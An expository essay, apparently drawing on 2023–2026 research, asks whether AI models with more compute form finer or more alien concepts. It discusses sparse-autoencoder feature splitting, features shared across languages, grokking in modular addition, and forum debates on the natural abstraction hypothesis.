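Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general models of 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. In an informal trial described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro unlabelled observations of a simulated Sun and Mars. It arrived at a combination of two circles, roughly as Copernicus had, but not at ellipses. Both tests measured whether a model could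 recognise a law in unlabelled numbers, not whether it knew the law. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

A general model can also store a law outside its weights. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as it played them, and a model could also write down a law of motion and then run it as a program. Reading forces from the model's internal activity might miss such a law entirely.

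*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether size helps specialised networks. It compares five designs on eight kinds of physical process, including waves and turbulent flow. Each design came in small, medium and large versions, already trained on other physics data. The medium and large versions did worse than the small one in a quarter of the comparisons. Errors grew most when the time between observations fell outside the range used in training, reaching seven or eight times their usual level in the hardest cases. A network that had learned how the process unfolds from moment to moment should have made smaller errors, because changing the interval doesn't change the physical law.

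A network can also succeed at a task without predicting its surroundings well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, partly by predicting what will happen next. Some earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then made one system, TD-MPC2, plan with those predictions alone, without its trained components for estimating rewards and choosing actions. When it had learned from images, its performance dropped sharply on the pendulum and a similar balancing task.

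## Finer features and shared rules in neural networks

The researchers who studied orbit models knew which quantities to look for, because Kepler and Newton had already named them. Nobody has a list of such quantities for a language model, so researchers often start with a tool that searches for recurring patterns, called features, in the network's internal activity, and then work out what each feature responds to. A larger network or a larger tool can lead to a longer and finer list of features, but only the changes that come from a larger network are evidence about what larger learners do.

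### How a sparse autoencoder splits features

The obvious place to look is the single neuron, but neurons are hard to interpret. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the network had more features than neurons and represented each feature as a pattern across many neurons. To recover the patterns, they trained a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity of the first as

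x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of 512 numbers giving the neurons' activity at one token, and b is a fixed starting point. Each d is a fixed pattern across the 512 neurons, and the full set of patterns is the dictionary. Each f is zero or greater and gives the strength of one pattern at that token. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the squared error in x plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, so that only a few patterns are active at a time. In rate-distortion theory's terms, the error is a distortion, and the penalty loosely takes the place of the rate.

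Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small transformer. With 512 features, one feature responded to all text in base64, a format for writing computer files as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 features, three responded to base64: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 features, many more did. This division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting.

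The finer features reflect real differences in what the network does. The smallest dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary had one version for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. The transformer was the same in every case, so it was making these distinctions even when the smallest dictionary didn't show them. The researchers chose the dictionary size, much as the astronomer chose how many digits to plot.

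The splits didn't form a tree, either, because some features of a small dictionary both split and merged to form the features of a larger one. The same happened with the best summaries of a Gaussian value when the budget grew from two bits to three. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that an ideal set of "true features" exists, which a dictionary of unlimited size would return. On that view, a small dictionary is a blurred version of the ideal one, and a larger dictionary is always an improvement.

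### Blue squares and Einstein

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this idea using eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They copied features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already contained that information, and the copied feature added it a second time.

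They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. So larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack, though the gains shrink as the dictionaries grow. Going from 768 to 1,536 features reduced the average squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

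Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features of a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen using three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Since the penalty applies to active features, training favours the nine combined features.

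The nine features give a longer total description than separate features for colour and shape. If all combinations are equally common, it takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to specify which one is present with either dictionary, but the larger dictionary itself takes longer to write down. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 100 features instead of 20. The sparsity penalty applies to the use of the dictionary and not to its length, so it can lead to a long list of features where a short rule would do.

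To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 patterns of one large dictionary. It rebuilt each pattern from about four of 2,304 more general ones. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany, space and words beginning with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

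The general patterns were similar to the features of a dictionary with 3,072 entries trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that many fine features are combinations of coarser ones. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the large dictionary's patterns. Some of the rest may be detail that the general patterns don't capture, such as what distinguishes one famous German scientist from another. The experiments covered only two language models, and Leask and colleagues leave open whether any true set of features exists. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

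None of this shows that a larger model makes finer distinctions. Comparing a small model and a large one using dictionaries of the same size wouldn't settle the question either. If the large model has more features, its dictionary has to lump more of them together, which could make the model look coarser than it is.

### Human categories in models of different sizes

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people with more than 40 language models, which have between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The human data come from psychology experiments in the 1970s, in which people judged how good an example each item was of its category, such as how good an example of furniture a chair is. Together, the data from these experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

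The researchers grouped each model's item embeddings with k-means, which looks for a given number of clusters with as little spread within each as possible. They then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Average agreement was about 0.45 for the embeddings that enter the first layer and about 0.55 for each model's best layer.

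The models' size mattered less than their design. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. BERT is an encoder, a network trained to represent a whole text, whereas most current language models are decoders, trained to predict the next token. The study included only fairly small encoders, so it doesn't show how a very large one would do.

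This test also could not have detected finer categories in the larger models, because the researchers set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories. A model that distinguished twice as many kinds of furniture would not have scored any higher.

A second test is more relevant because it examines detail within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model's embeddings reflect this, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The input embeddings' correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most decoders, and larger decoders did not do consistently better. The layers that best separated the categories correlated even less with the ratings. This is only weak evidence against the idea that size alone brings finer concepts, since a model might answer questions about typical birds correctly even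 if the distances between its embeddings don't reflect typicality.

Shani and colleagues also scored the groupings by a sum of two terms:

information in the grouping + β × average squared spread within groups.

The information term is the number of bits an item's group reveals about which item it is. For example, 552 items in ten equal groups give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Splitting every group in two adds one bit, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the spread enough. With β set to 1, the clusters from every model had a lower total than the human categories. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning and help with flexible reasoning.

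However, the comparison favours the models. The spread is a distance between embeddings, and k-means chooses its clusters to make that distance small. People formed their categories without reference to any model's embeddings, and for purposes such as deciding what to eat. A lower total therefore shows that k-means reduced the distance it was designed to reduce, but it is weak evidence that people compress less than models do. It also doesn't show whether a bigger model compresses more or less than a smaller one.

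The study has firmer evidence about training. The researchers examined 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, from early in training to the end. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. After that it improved slowly, while the layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Since the number of parameters never changed, more training produced both the broad categories and their later reorganisation.

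### One feature for several languages

Translation gives a cleaner test of shared structure, because sentences in different languages can have the same meaning and no words in common. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. They did the same with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers. Haiku's advantage was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't share an alphabet.

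They also examined how Haiku responds when asked for the opposite of "small" in three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three versions, while other features represented the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original request. They had to amplify the new features to six times their normal strength, but the result shows that the shared features affect the answer.

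This arrangement combines the two kinds of abstraction. A feature that responds to both "small" and "petit" coarse-grains, because it drops the difference between them. The language features keep that difference, so the network can still answer in French. Separating meaning from language is also structural compression, because a few general parts replace a long list of combinations, as with colours and shapes. If a network stored 1,000 pairs of opposites separately in each of 50 languages, it would need 50,000 pairs. With shared meanings it needs 1,000, plus the links between words and meanings that it uses for everything else.

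Some features cover even more varied material. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the same feature can respond to eyes in a face drawn with keyboard characters, in code for a drawing, and in prose in various languages. The researchers found such features in models ranging from the older Haiku 3.5 to the newer Sonnet 4.5.

### What the overlap scores depend on

In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee found that the overlap score rises with the length of the text. To check whether longer texts simply activate more features by accident, they compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, while for unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less. This suggests, as they had expected, that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes the text. Because the score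 depends on length, scores from texts of different lengths aren't comparable.

The dictionary affects the score too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The average overlap was 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. In one middle layer, a sentence activated about 22 features. Two such sentences would score 0.39 if they shared about 12 features and 0.13 if they shared five. With the same model and sentences, a dictionary 16 times as large gave lower scores.

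Karne repeated the measurement on versions of Gemma with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, using dictionaries of equal size. All three models had the same overall pattern, with sharing across languages well above the baseline. So even the smallest model, with a twenty-seventh of the largest model's parameters, had the basic structure, though its results were noisier.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides some support for Anthropic's finding. It searched 13 languages separately for features that were active more often in toxic text than in harmless text. The ten best features overlapped somewhat more between languages in a model with eight billion parameters than in one with 1.7 billion. In the larger model, features found in English were also better at detecting toxic text in other languages. But they worked less well in languages more distant from English, and especially poorly in Amharic.

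A comparison across model families suggests the opposite. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve school mathematics problems in six languages. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in every language and measured what fraction of its 128 active features two languages shared.

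| Model | Parameters | Active features shared between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B | 4 billion and 1.7 billion | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in deeper layers |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models behaved almost the same way, although one has more than twice as many parameters. Models of about the same size differed greatly. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale, but the families also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data.

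They also tested whether shared features do the same job in each language, by replacing their values in one language with the values from another and checking how much the model's next prediction changed. With a dictionary trained to make the languages look more alike, the swaps changed predictions less in every layer tested of both Qwen models. In Gemma, the swaps changed predictions more in every layer even though the languages looked more alike, so features that appear to be shared may not be interchangeable in the network's computation.

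Karne's results point to a similar problem with the names researchers give to features. In a late layer of Gemma-3-27B, features with topic labels failed to respond to 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian translations in Latin script, and 35% of the same translations in Cyrillic. The two scripts correspond letter for letter, so the meaning was identical. A feature labeled "airport" may therefore be only partly shared across languages and scripts.

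It is a little surprising that larger models share more features, because sharing saves space and small networks have less of it. One possible explanation is that networks need a lot of training to find shared features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model with one billion parameters, and found that overlap between languages increased during training while the model's size stayed fixed. Overlap was highest among languages with a common script, such as English and French. Arabic, which made up 5% of the training data, shared more features than Hindi, which made up 2%.

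The mixture of languages in the training data may not be decisive. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on several different mixtures and found highly similar features across languages. Anthropic compared two models that may differ in their training as well as their size. The comparison is good evidence that the more capable model has more shared structure, but it can't establish that the extra parameters are the reason.

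### From 12,769 sums to a few rotations

Nobody can list everything a language model might have memorised, but small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to check. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied transformers that learned addition on a clock face, the counterpart of the division task that Song and Ye used. The standard version has 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

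There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, since each answer is one of 113 possibilities and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits. A network can memorise the part of the table it is trained on, but this doesn't help with the other pairs.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained networks instead turn each number into an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. Each hour spans 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees. The number 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees. These add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of hour 37.

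The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the rules of school trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w is the angle for one hour. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

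With only one clock, the top scores are nearly tied. In the example, hour 37 scores 1 and hour 38 scores 0.998, so a small error could reverse their order. The network therefore uses several clocks, with hands that turn at different speeds, or frequencies. On a clock whose hand moves 40 times as far for each hour, hour 38 scores only −0.61. Each clock has near-ties, but they involve different hours, so adding the scores from all the clocks leaves the right answer clearly ahead.

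According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight frequencies. A network with five frequencies needs a cosine and a sine for each of the 113 hours on each clock. That makes 1,130 numbers, all of which follow from the five frequencies, instead of 12,769 table entries. The rule also covers pairs that were missing from the training data, which makes this one of the clearest cases of structural compression found inside a network.

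A programmer would use a shorter rule than rotation, adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result was 113 or more, with no trigonometry. Rotations suit a network built from multiplications and additions, and the details depend on the kind of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also notes that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a clock with 113 hours. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an early advantage.

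### Memorising first, then compressing

The networks first answered the training questions correctly while failing on new ones. Much later, they suddenly succeeded on both, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that gradual changes inside the network led to this sudden improvement. The network first memorised the training answers. It then built up the rotations alongside the memorised answers, which continued to interfere with them. Finally, it removed the memorised part. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which reproduced the result for a 113-hour clock, places the sudden improvement in this last stage, once the general method is strong enough to compete with the memorised answers.

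A later study, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), measured the network's complexity during this process by the size of the file that remains after lossy compression of the network. This size rose as the network memorised and fell as it generalised. A network that only memorises has no simpler solution to switch to, so its complexity stays high. The file size is only an upper limit on the network's Kolmogorov complexity, but its rise and fall are what one would expect if the network had replaced a memorised table with a rule.

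*Grokking as Compression* (2023) reported a similar result with an earlier measure, the linear mapping number, which is roughly the number of straight-line pieces in the function that a network computes. This number fell steadily from when the network had memorised its training data to when it could answer new questions. On one task, a bit-by-bit comparison of two binary numbers, it briefly rose again after the network had generalised, so networks don't always simplify steadily.

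In these experiments, the network's number of parameters stays the same. The change from table to rule comes from further training, so it is evidence about search and training compute. It doesn't show what a larger network would do, though in Song and Ye's experiments the largest networks were the ones that memorised first.

The rule also lets the network make finer distinctions. Before grokking, it could reliably distinguish the right answer from its neighbours only for pairs in its training data. Afterwards it could also do this for new pairs, so the finer distinctions came from better compression, as in Cassirer's number series.

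Large language models sometimes combine several methods instead of using one general rule. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of last digits to find that the total ends in 5, and together they give 95. The first route discards the numbers' exact values, and the second stores a table of 100 digit pairs instead of the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100.

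The model also uses the same small table outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 and 9 helped it predict the year of publication, because that year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

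## The argument that more compute means finer concepts

Nobody can yet train a network a million times larger than today's to see what concepts it forms, so people who want to predict this start from why minds abstract. They argue, roughly, that minds lump things together and look for rules because they can't store or process every detail. On this view, a mind with more computing power has less need to do this, so it will think in finer detail, and eventually in more detail than people can follow. The argument appears mostly in essays and forum posts, and few people who use part of it commit to every step.

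### A game with 36 pixels

The argument starts from the idea that abstractions are efficient descriptions, so they are useful when computing power is limited. A mind that could model every detail of the world perfectly would not need them. Harwood (2024) makes this point in *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Harwood's example is a game on a grid of six by six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. At the end, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program can play perfectly by listing what to do at each of the 36 pixels for each colour, which takes 72 instructions. It can also treat each half as a unit, which takes four instructions and a definition of the halves. Harwood imagines that a learner trained with a heavy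 penalty for long programs ends up using the halves, while one trained without the penalty ends up with the list.

The example gives the argument only limited support, because both programs flip the same pixels and score 36, even though the longer one treats every pixel separately. Without the penalty, a learner can use the list but has no reason to prefer it, just as Genewein and Braun's agent had no reason to make useless distinctions. The list's extra length would be justified if the target pattern were irregular, as nearly all of the 2³⁶ possible patterns are. Extra memory is therefore most useful when the details matter and follow no rule.

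Harwood concludes that minds share abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, and doesn't predict that powerful AI will think in detail. To show the effect of goals, Harwood introduces a player who wants white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle four-by-four square, and so has no use for the concepts of a top half and a bottom half.

One commenter then put both players on the same board, where each has to predict what the other will do. Each player therefore needs both ways of dividing the grid, which together give four regions. Both want the upper part of the middle square (eight pixels) black and the lower part of the rim (ten pixels) white, and they compete over the other 18. So a learner may need finer categories because there is more to predict, even if its compute stays the same.

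### What matters far away

The main opposing view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In the definition quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, he claims that for most systems, the information that matters "far away" from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so it takes far fewer numbers to specify. He adds that these low-dimensional summaries are the concepts people already use, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

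A star, for example, contains about 10⁵⁷ particles, but a distant planet's orbit depends on almost nothing about them except their total mass and centre of mass. If the star is slightly flattened, its shape adds a small extra force that falls with the fourth power of the distance. The main pull falls with the square, so at ten times the distance the extra force is a hundred times smaller relative to the main pull. An astronomer with a bigger computer could keep track of the shape, but this would hardly improve her predictions for a distant planet.

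Wentworth's earlier post, *What is Abstraction?* (2019), explains how to construct such a summary by starting with a detailed model and a set of questions, keeping exactly the information that bears on the questions, and discarding the rest. For a gas in a container, the temperature, volume and number of particles are enough to predict the pressure. Wentworth points out that this method is too permissive, because anyone can choose questions to suit a given summary. A summary is natural only if a large set of questions about the system requires roughly the same information.

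A commenter offered an example of a concept that fails this test. Someone might want as many DNA sequences as possible whose MD5 hash is a prime number. (An MD5 hash is a 128-bit number computed by scrambling the data.) That person would find it useful to divide sequences by whether their hashes are prime. Wentworth replied that writing DNA as a string of four symbols is useful for a very wide range of goals, while the hashes are useful for few.

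Another commenter asked whether an abstraction also has to make the questions easier to compute. Wentworth answered that he had effectively assumed infinite compute. This undermines the idea that abstractions exist only because minds are limited. By his definition, the summary is small because most of the detail makes no difference to the answers. A mind without limits could keep all the detail without answering those questions any better.

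But his reason for expecting different minds to share these summaries does depend on how much compute reasoning takes. In a comment on Harwood's post, he describes three ways to reason about a system. A mind can work at the lower level, which is correct but takes a lot of compute. It can use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, and make mistakes. Or it can use natural abstractions, which he thinks are necessary for any reasoning that is both correct and light on compute. A full quantum simulation of the world might take exponentially more compute, so he expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions. Harwood found this clarifying and narrowed the original point to say that a system has less need for abstractions if its compute is unconstrained, or if nothing in its training favours short or quick programs.

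So the two largely agree about a mind without limits. Forecasts depend on whether more compute brings a real learner anywhere near that point, and the memory needed to represent physical systems exactly supports Wentworth's view. Storing the state of n two-state quantum particles takes 2ⁿ numbers in general. Doubling the memory makes room for one more particle, and a trillion times as much memory makes room for about 40 more. Approximate simulations need far less compute, but only because they leave out detail, so they are abstractions too.

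Wentworth also expects the natural abstractions in any environment to form a discrete set rather than a continuous range. If he is right, a learner with more compute would adopt more of the set instead of drawing ever finer distinctions. But not everything has natural stopping points. For example, the best summary of a Gaussian quantity gets steadily more accurate with every extra bit.

He makes one exception. In another forum discussion, he wrote that people should still be able to use an AI's unfamiliar concepts, much as people who have never seen snow recognise it as a distinct thing when they first encounter it. But he added that this might stop being true with really huge hardware, because an AI could then handle abstractions too large for a human brain to hold. Such an AI would still be abstracting, even if people couldn't use its summaries.

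### Concepts that are foreign instead of fine

Concepts can also be hard to follow because they divide the world in unfamiliar ways. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this reading, Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. In an extreme case Wentworth imagines, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be too long to fit in the AI. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right.

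This is a claim about description length, and it doesn't require the AI's concepts to be finer than ours. In the pixel game, one player divides the grid into top and bottom and the other into rim and middle. Both use two categories, but neither can express the other's division without referring to individual pixels.

Yudkowsky's comment under the post is more qualified. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if an AI thought about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts related to actions, and least in those that depend on the mind's own workings. "Easy to understand" is one of these, because what counts as easy depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI that had nothing like effort might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Its categories would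 be finer than our single notion because it had different methods, not because it had more compute. Yudkowsky also guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether developers can reliably direct an AI toward the goal they intend.

Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, comes closer to defending the whole argument. Detailed models take more computation to run. For instance, it takes far more to calculate a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics than from classical mechanics. Del Rivo expects this difference to matter less as AI advances. But the essay also gives a reason to doubt the prediction of finer detail, which is that a more advanced abstraction can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires, because the learner recognises the problem as an instance of a structure it already knows.

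Del Rivo's forecast depends on the type of concept. The essay reproduces a chart by interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in which models' abstractions become clearer as they approach human ability and more alien beyond it. Del Rivo doubts that everyday concepts such as dogs will become alien, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. Alien concepts are more likely in mathematics and fundamental physics, where human concepts have changed a great deal since the ancient Greeks. An AI might also invent concepts for new activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess. Most of these predictions are about new structure and depend little on the AI keeping more detail.

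*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), another forum post, takes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast and efficiently, but this depended on both having a backbone. Squid, which lack one, live in the same water and look quite different. The post predicts that learners will likewise arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar data and pressures, but it doesn't assume that those abstractions are features of the world itself. Every physical mind, however powerful, is under some pressure to compress, because computation always uses resources.

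The post uses "compression" for both kinds of abstraction. Treating an apple as an object replaces about 10²⁵ quantities with a few, such as its position and momentum, and discards the rest. Learning that 3 + 2 = 5 replaces separate facts about apples, oranges and sheep with one reusable rule. The need to save bits favours both kinds, but more memory reduces that need, while more time gives a learner a better chance of finding the rule.

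The post's main case study is image classifiers. Ordinary classifiers label most photographs as people would, but a barely visible change can make one label a picture of an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, to turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. The post attributes this to the consistency requirement. If that is right, how closely a network's concepts match ours depends partly on its design, not on compute alone.

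One comment on the post defends the stronger hypothesis by arguing that learners need to share only two pressures, to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, and that both are nearly universal. Present AI systems aren't a very good test of this, because they learn mostly from human data. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that these systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". Agreement between today's models and people is therefore only weak evidence about an AI that gathers its own data with its own instruments.

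### More detail and more rules are separate predictions

The argument that more compute means finer concepts combines two claims. The first is that a learner with more memory will keep more distinctions. The second is that a learner with more search or running time will find rules that people have missed.

The premise that minds group things because they can't hold every detail supports only the claim about bits. Even there, a learner may not use the extra memory, because a summary of what matters far away may already contain everything useful.

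The claim about rules instead assumes that the data have short descriptions that people haven't found because they lack the time or the search methods. Epiplexity grows with compute in some experiments, which gives this assumption some support, but whether it holds depends on the subject. A table of football results, for example, contains no hidden law for a longer search to find.

Memory and search can have opposite effects on a learner, so extra memory doesn't imply better rules. A learner with enough memory to store every case has less need for a rule, while more search makes it more likely to find one. In the pixel game, extra memory lets the learner store the list of 36 pixels, while extra search might let it discover the two halves. If "compute" covers both resources, then "more compute means less abstraction" may be true of memory and false of search, even for the same learner.

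Better rules don't imply finer concepts either. A new law may replace several old concepts with one, as gravitation did for moons and falling stones. It may also separate cases that look the same, as the rule for counting does with large numbers.

A rule can even reveal a hidden coarse distinction. A commenter on the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* post drew dots at random from two bell-shaped distributions, then smoothly warped the picture until no clusters were visible. Grouping the dots by distance finds nothing useful. But in the shortest description, each dot still comes from one of two distributions, and that description allows a decent guess about which one. A learner could need a lot of search to find this concept but hardly any memory to use it, since it has only two categories.

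### Too much to remember, or too much to work out

The last step in the argument is that people won't be able to follow the learner's concepts. This could happen in two ways, and a reader would need different help in each case.

A concept may contain too many distinctions for a person to hold in mind. Suppose an AI sorts patients into a million groups, each with its own best dose of a drug, and no formula connects the doses. Reading the list at one group a second would take nearly 12 days, and nobody would remember it. Because the list is incompressible, no explanation can be both complete and much shorter. A reader needs a lossy summary that suits her purpose and a way to look up details. A doctor needs the entry for one patient, while a health minister may need only average doses by age and an estimate of how far individual groups differ from them. The summary should also list the groups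 for which it is badly wrong. The same problem arises in Wentworth's exception for very large hardware and in his example of a translation that is too long to fit.

A concept may instead be a short rule whose consequences take too long to derive. The DNA example is a mild case. Its rule fits in a few lines of code, and about one sequence in 88 should satisfy it. Nobody can tell which ones by looking, but a computer can check a sequence almost at once. Objects with great logical depth are harder, because even a computer needs a long time to produce them from a short description.

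Dropping detail doesn't help with a rule of this kind. The rule is already short, and changing one letter of the DNA gives an unrelated hash. The reader needs someone or something to do the derivation for her, or to break it into intermediate results she can check one at a time. A theorem that provides a shortcut would be even better, if one exists. Intermediate results wouldn't help with the list of doses, because no entry follows from the others.

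A reader may not know which problem she faces. If she finds a short program that reproduces an AI's long list of categories, the difficulty was in the rule and its consequences. If she doesn't find one, the list may be irregular, or one may exist but be hard to find.

Mathematics has many short statements with long derivations. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the first proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude's computer-checked version has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had worked out with Claude. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*,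 the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Reading it at ten pages an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would take over 12 years. A proof checker can confirm every step, but people who want to know why the theorem is true still need a shorter argument or a good choice of intermediate results.

### A five-page answer that took decades to find

An answer can also be short and hard to find. One example is the invariant subspace problem, which AI settled in December 2026. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) introduces it through spaces with finitely many dimensions. There, every linear transformation with complex numbers keeps the points of at least one line on that line. For instance, the transformation that sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x + 2y) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), and it keeps every point of the line x = y on that line.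 This line is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians use such subspaces to break transformations into simpler pieces.

The problem is whether this still works in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary space. The transformation has to be bounded, meaning it can't stretch lengths by more than some fixed factor. The invariant subspace has to be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its own sequences, and it can't be the whole space or just the zero point.

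*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) recounts the earlier progress. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed transformations with no closed invariant subspace apart from the two trivial ones. Their examples were in Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined, so the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that the answer is no there too. The model had constructed a bounded transformation with no such subspace.

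Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. The paper's length is therefore a poor measure of how much searching the problem required. An expert can read the construction far faster than generations of mathematicians could find it. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, dates from 1859, and Alpöge's proof of it is extremely long.

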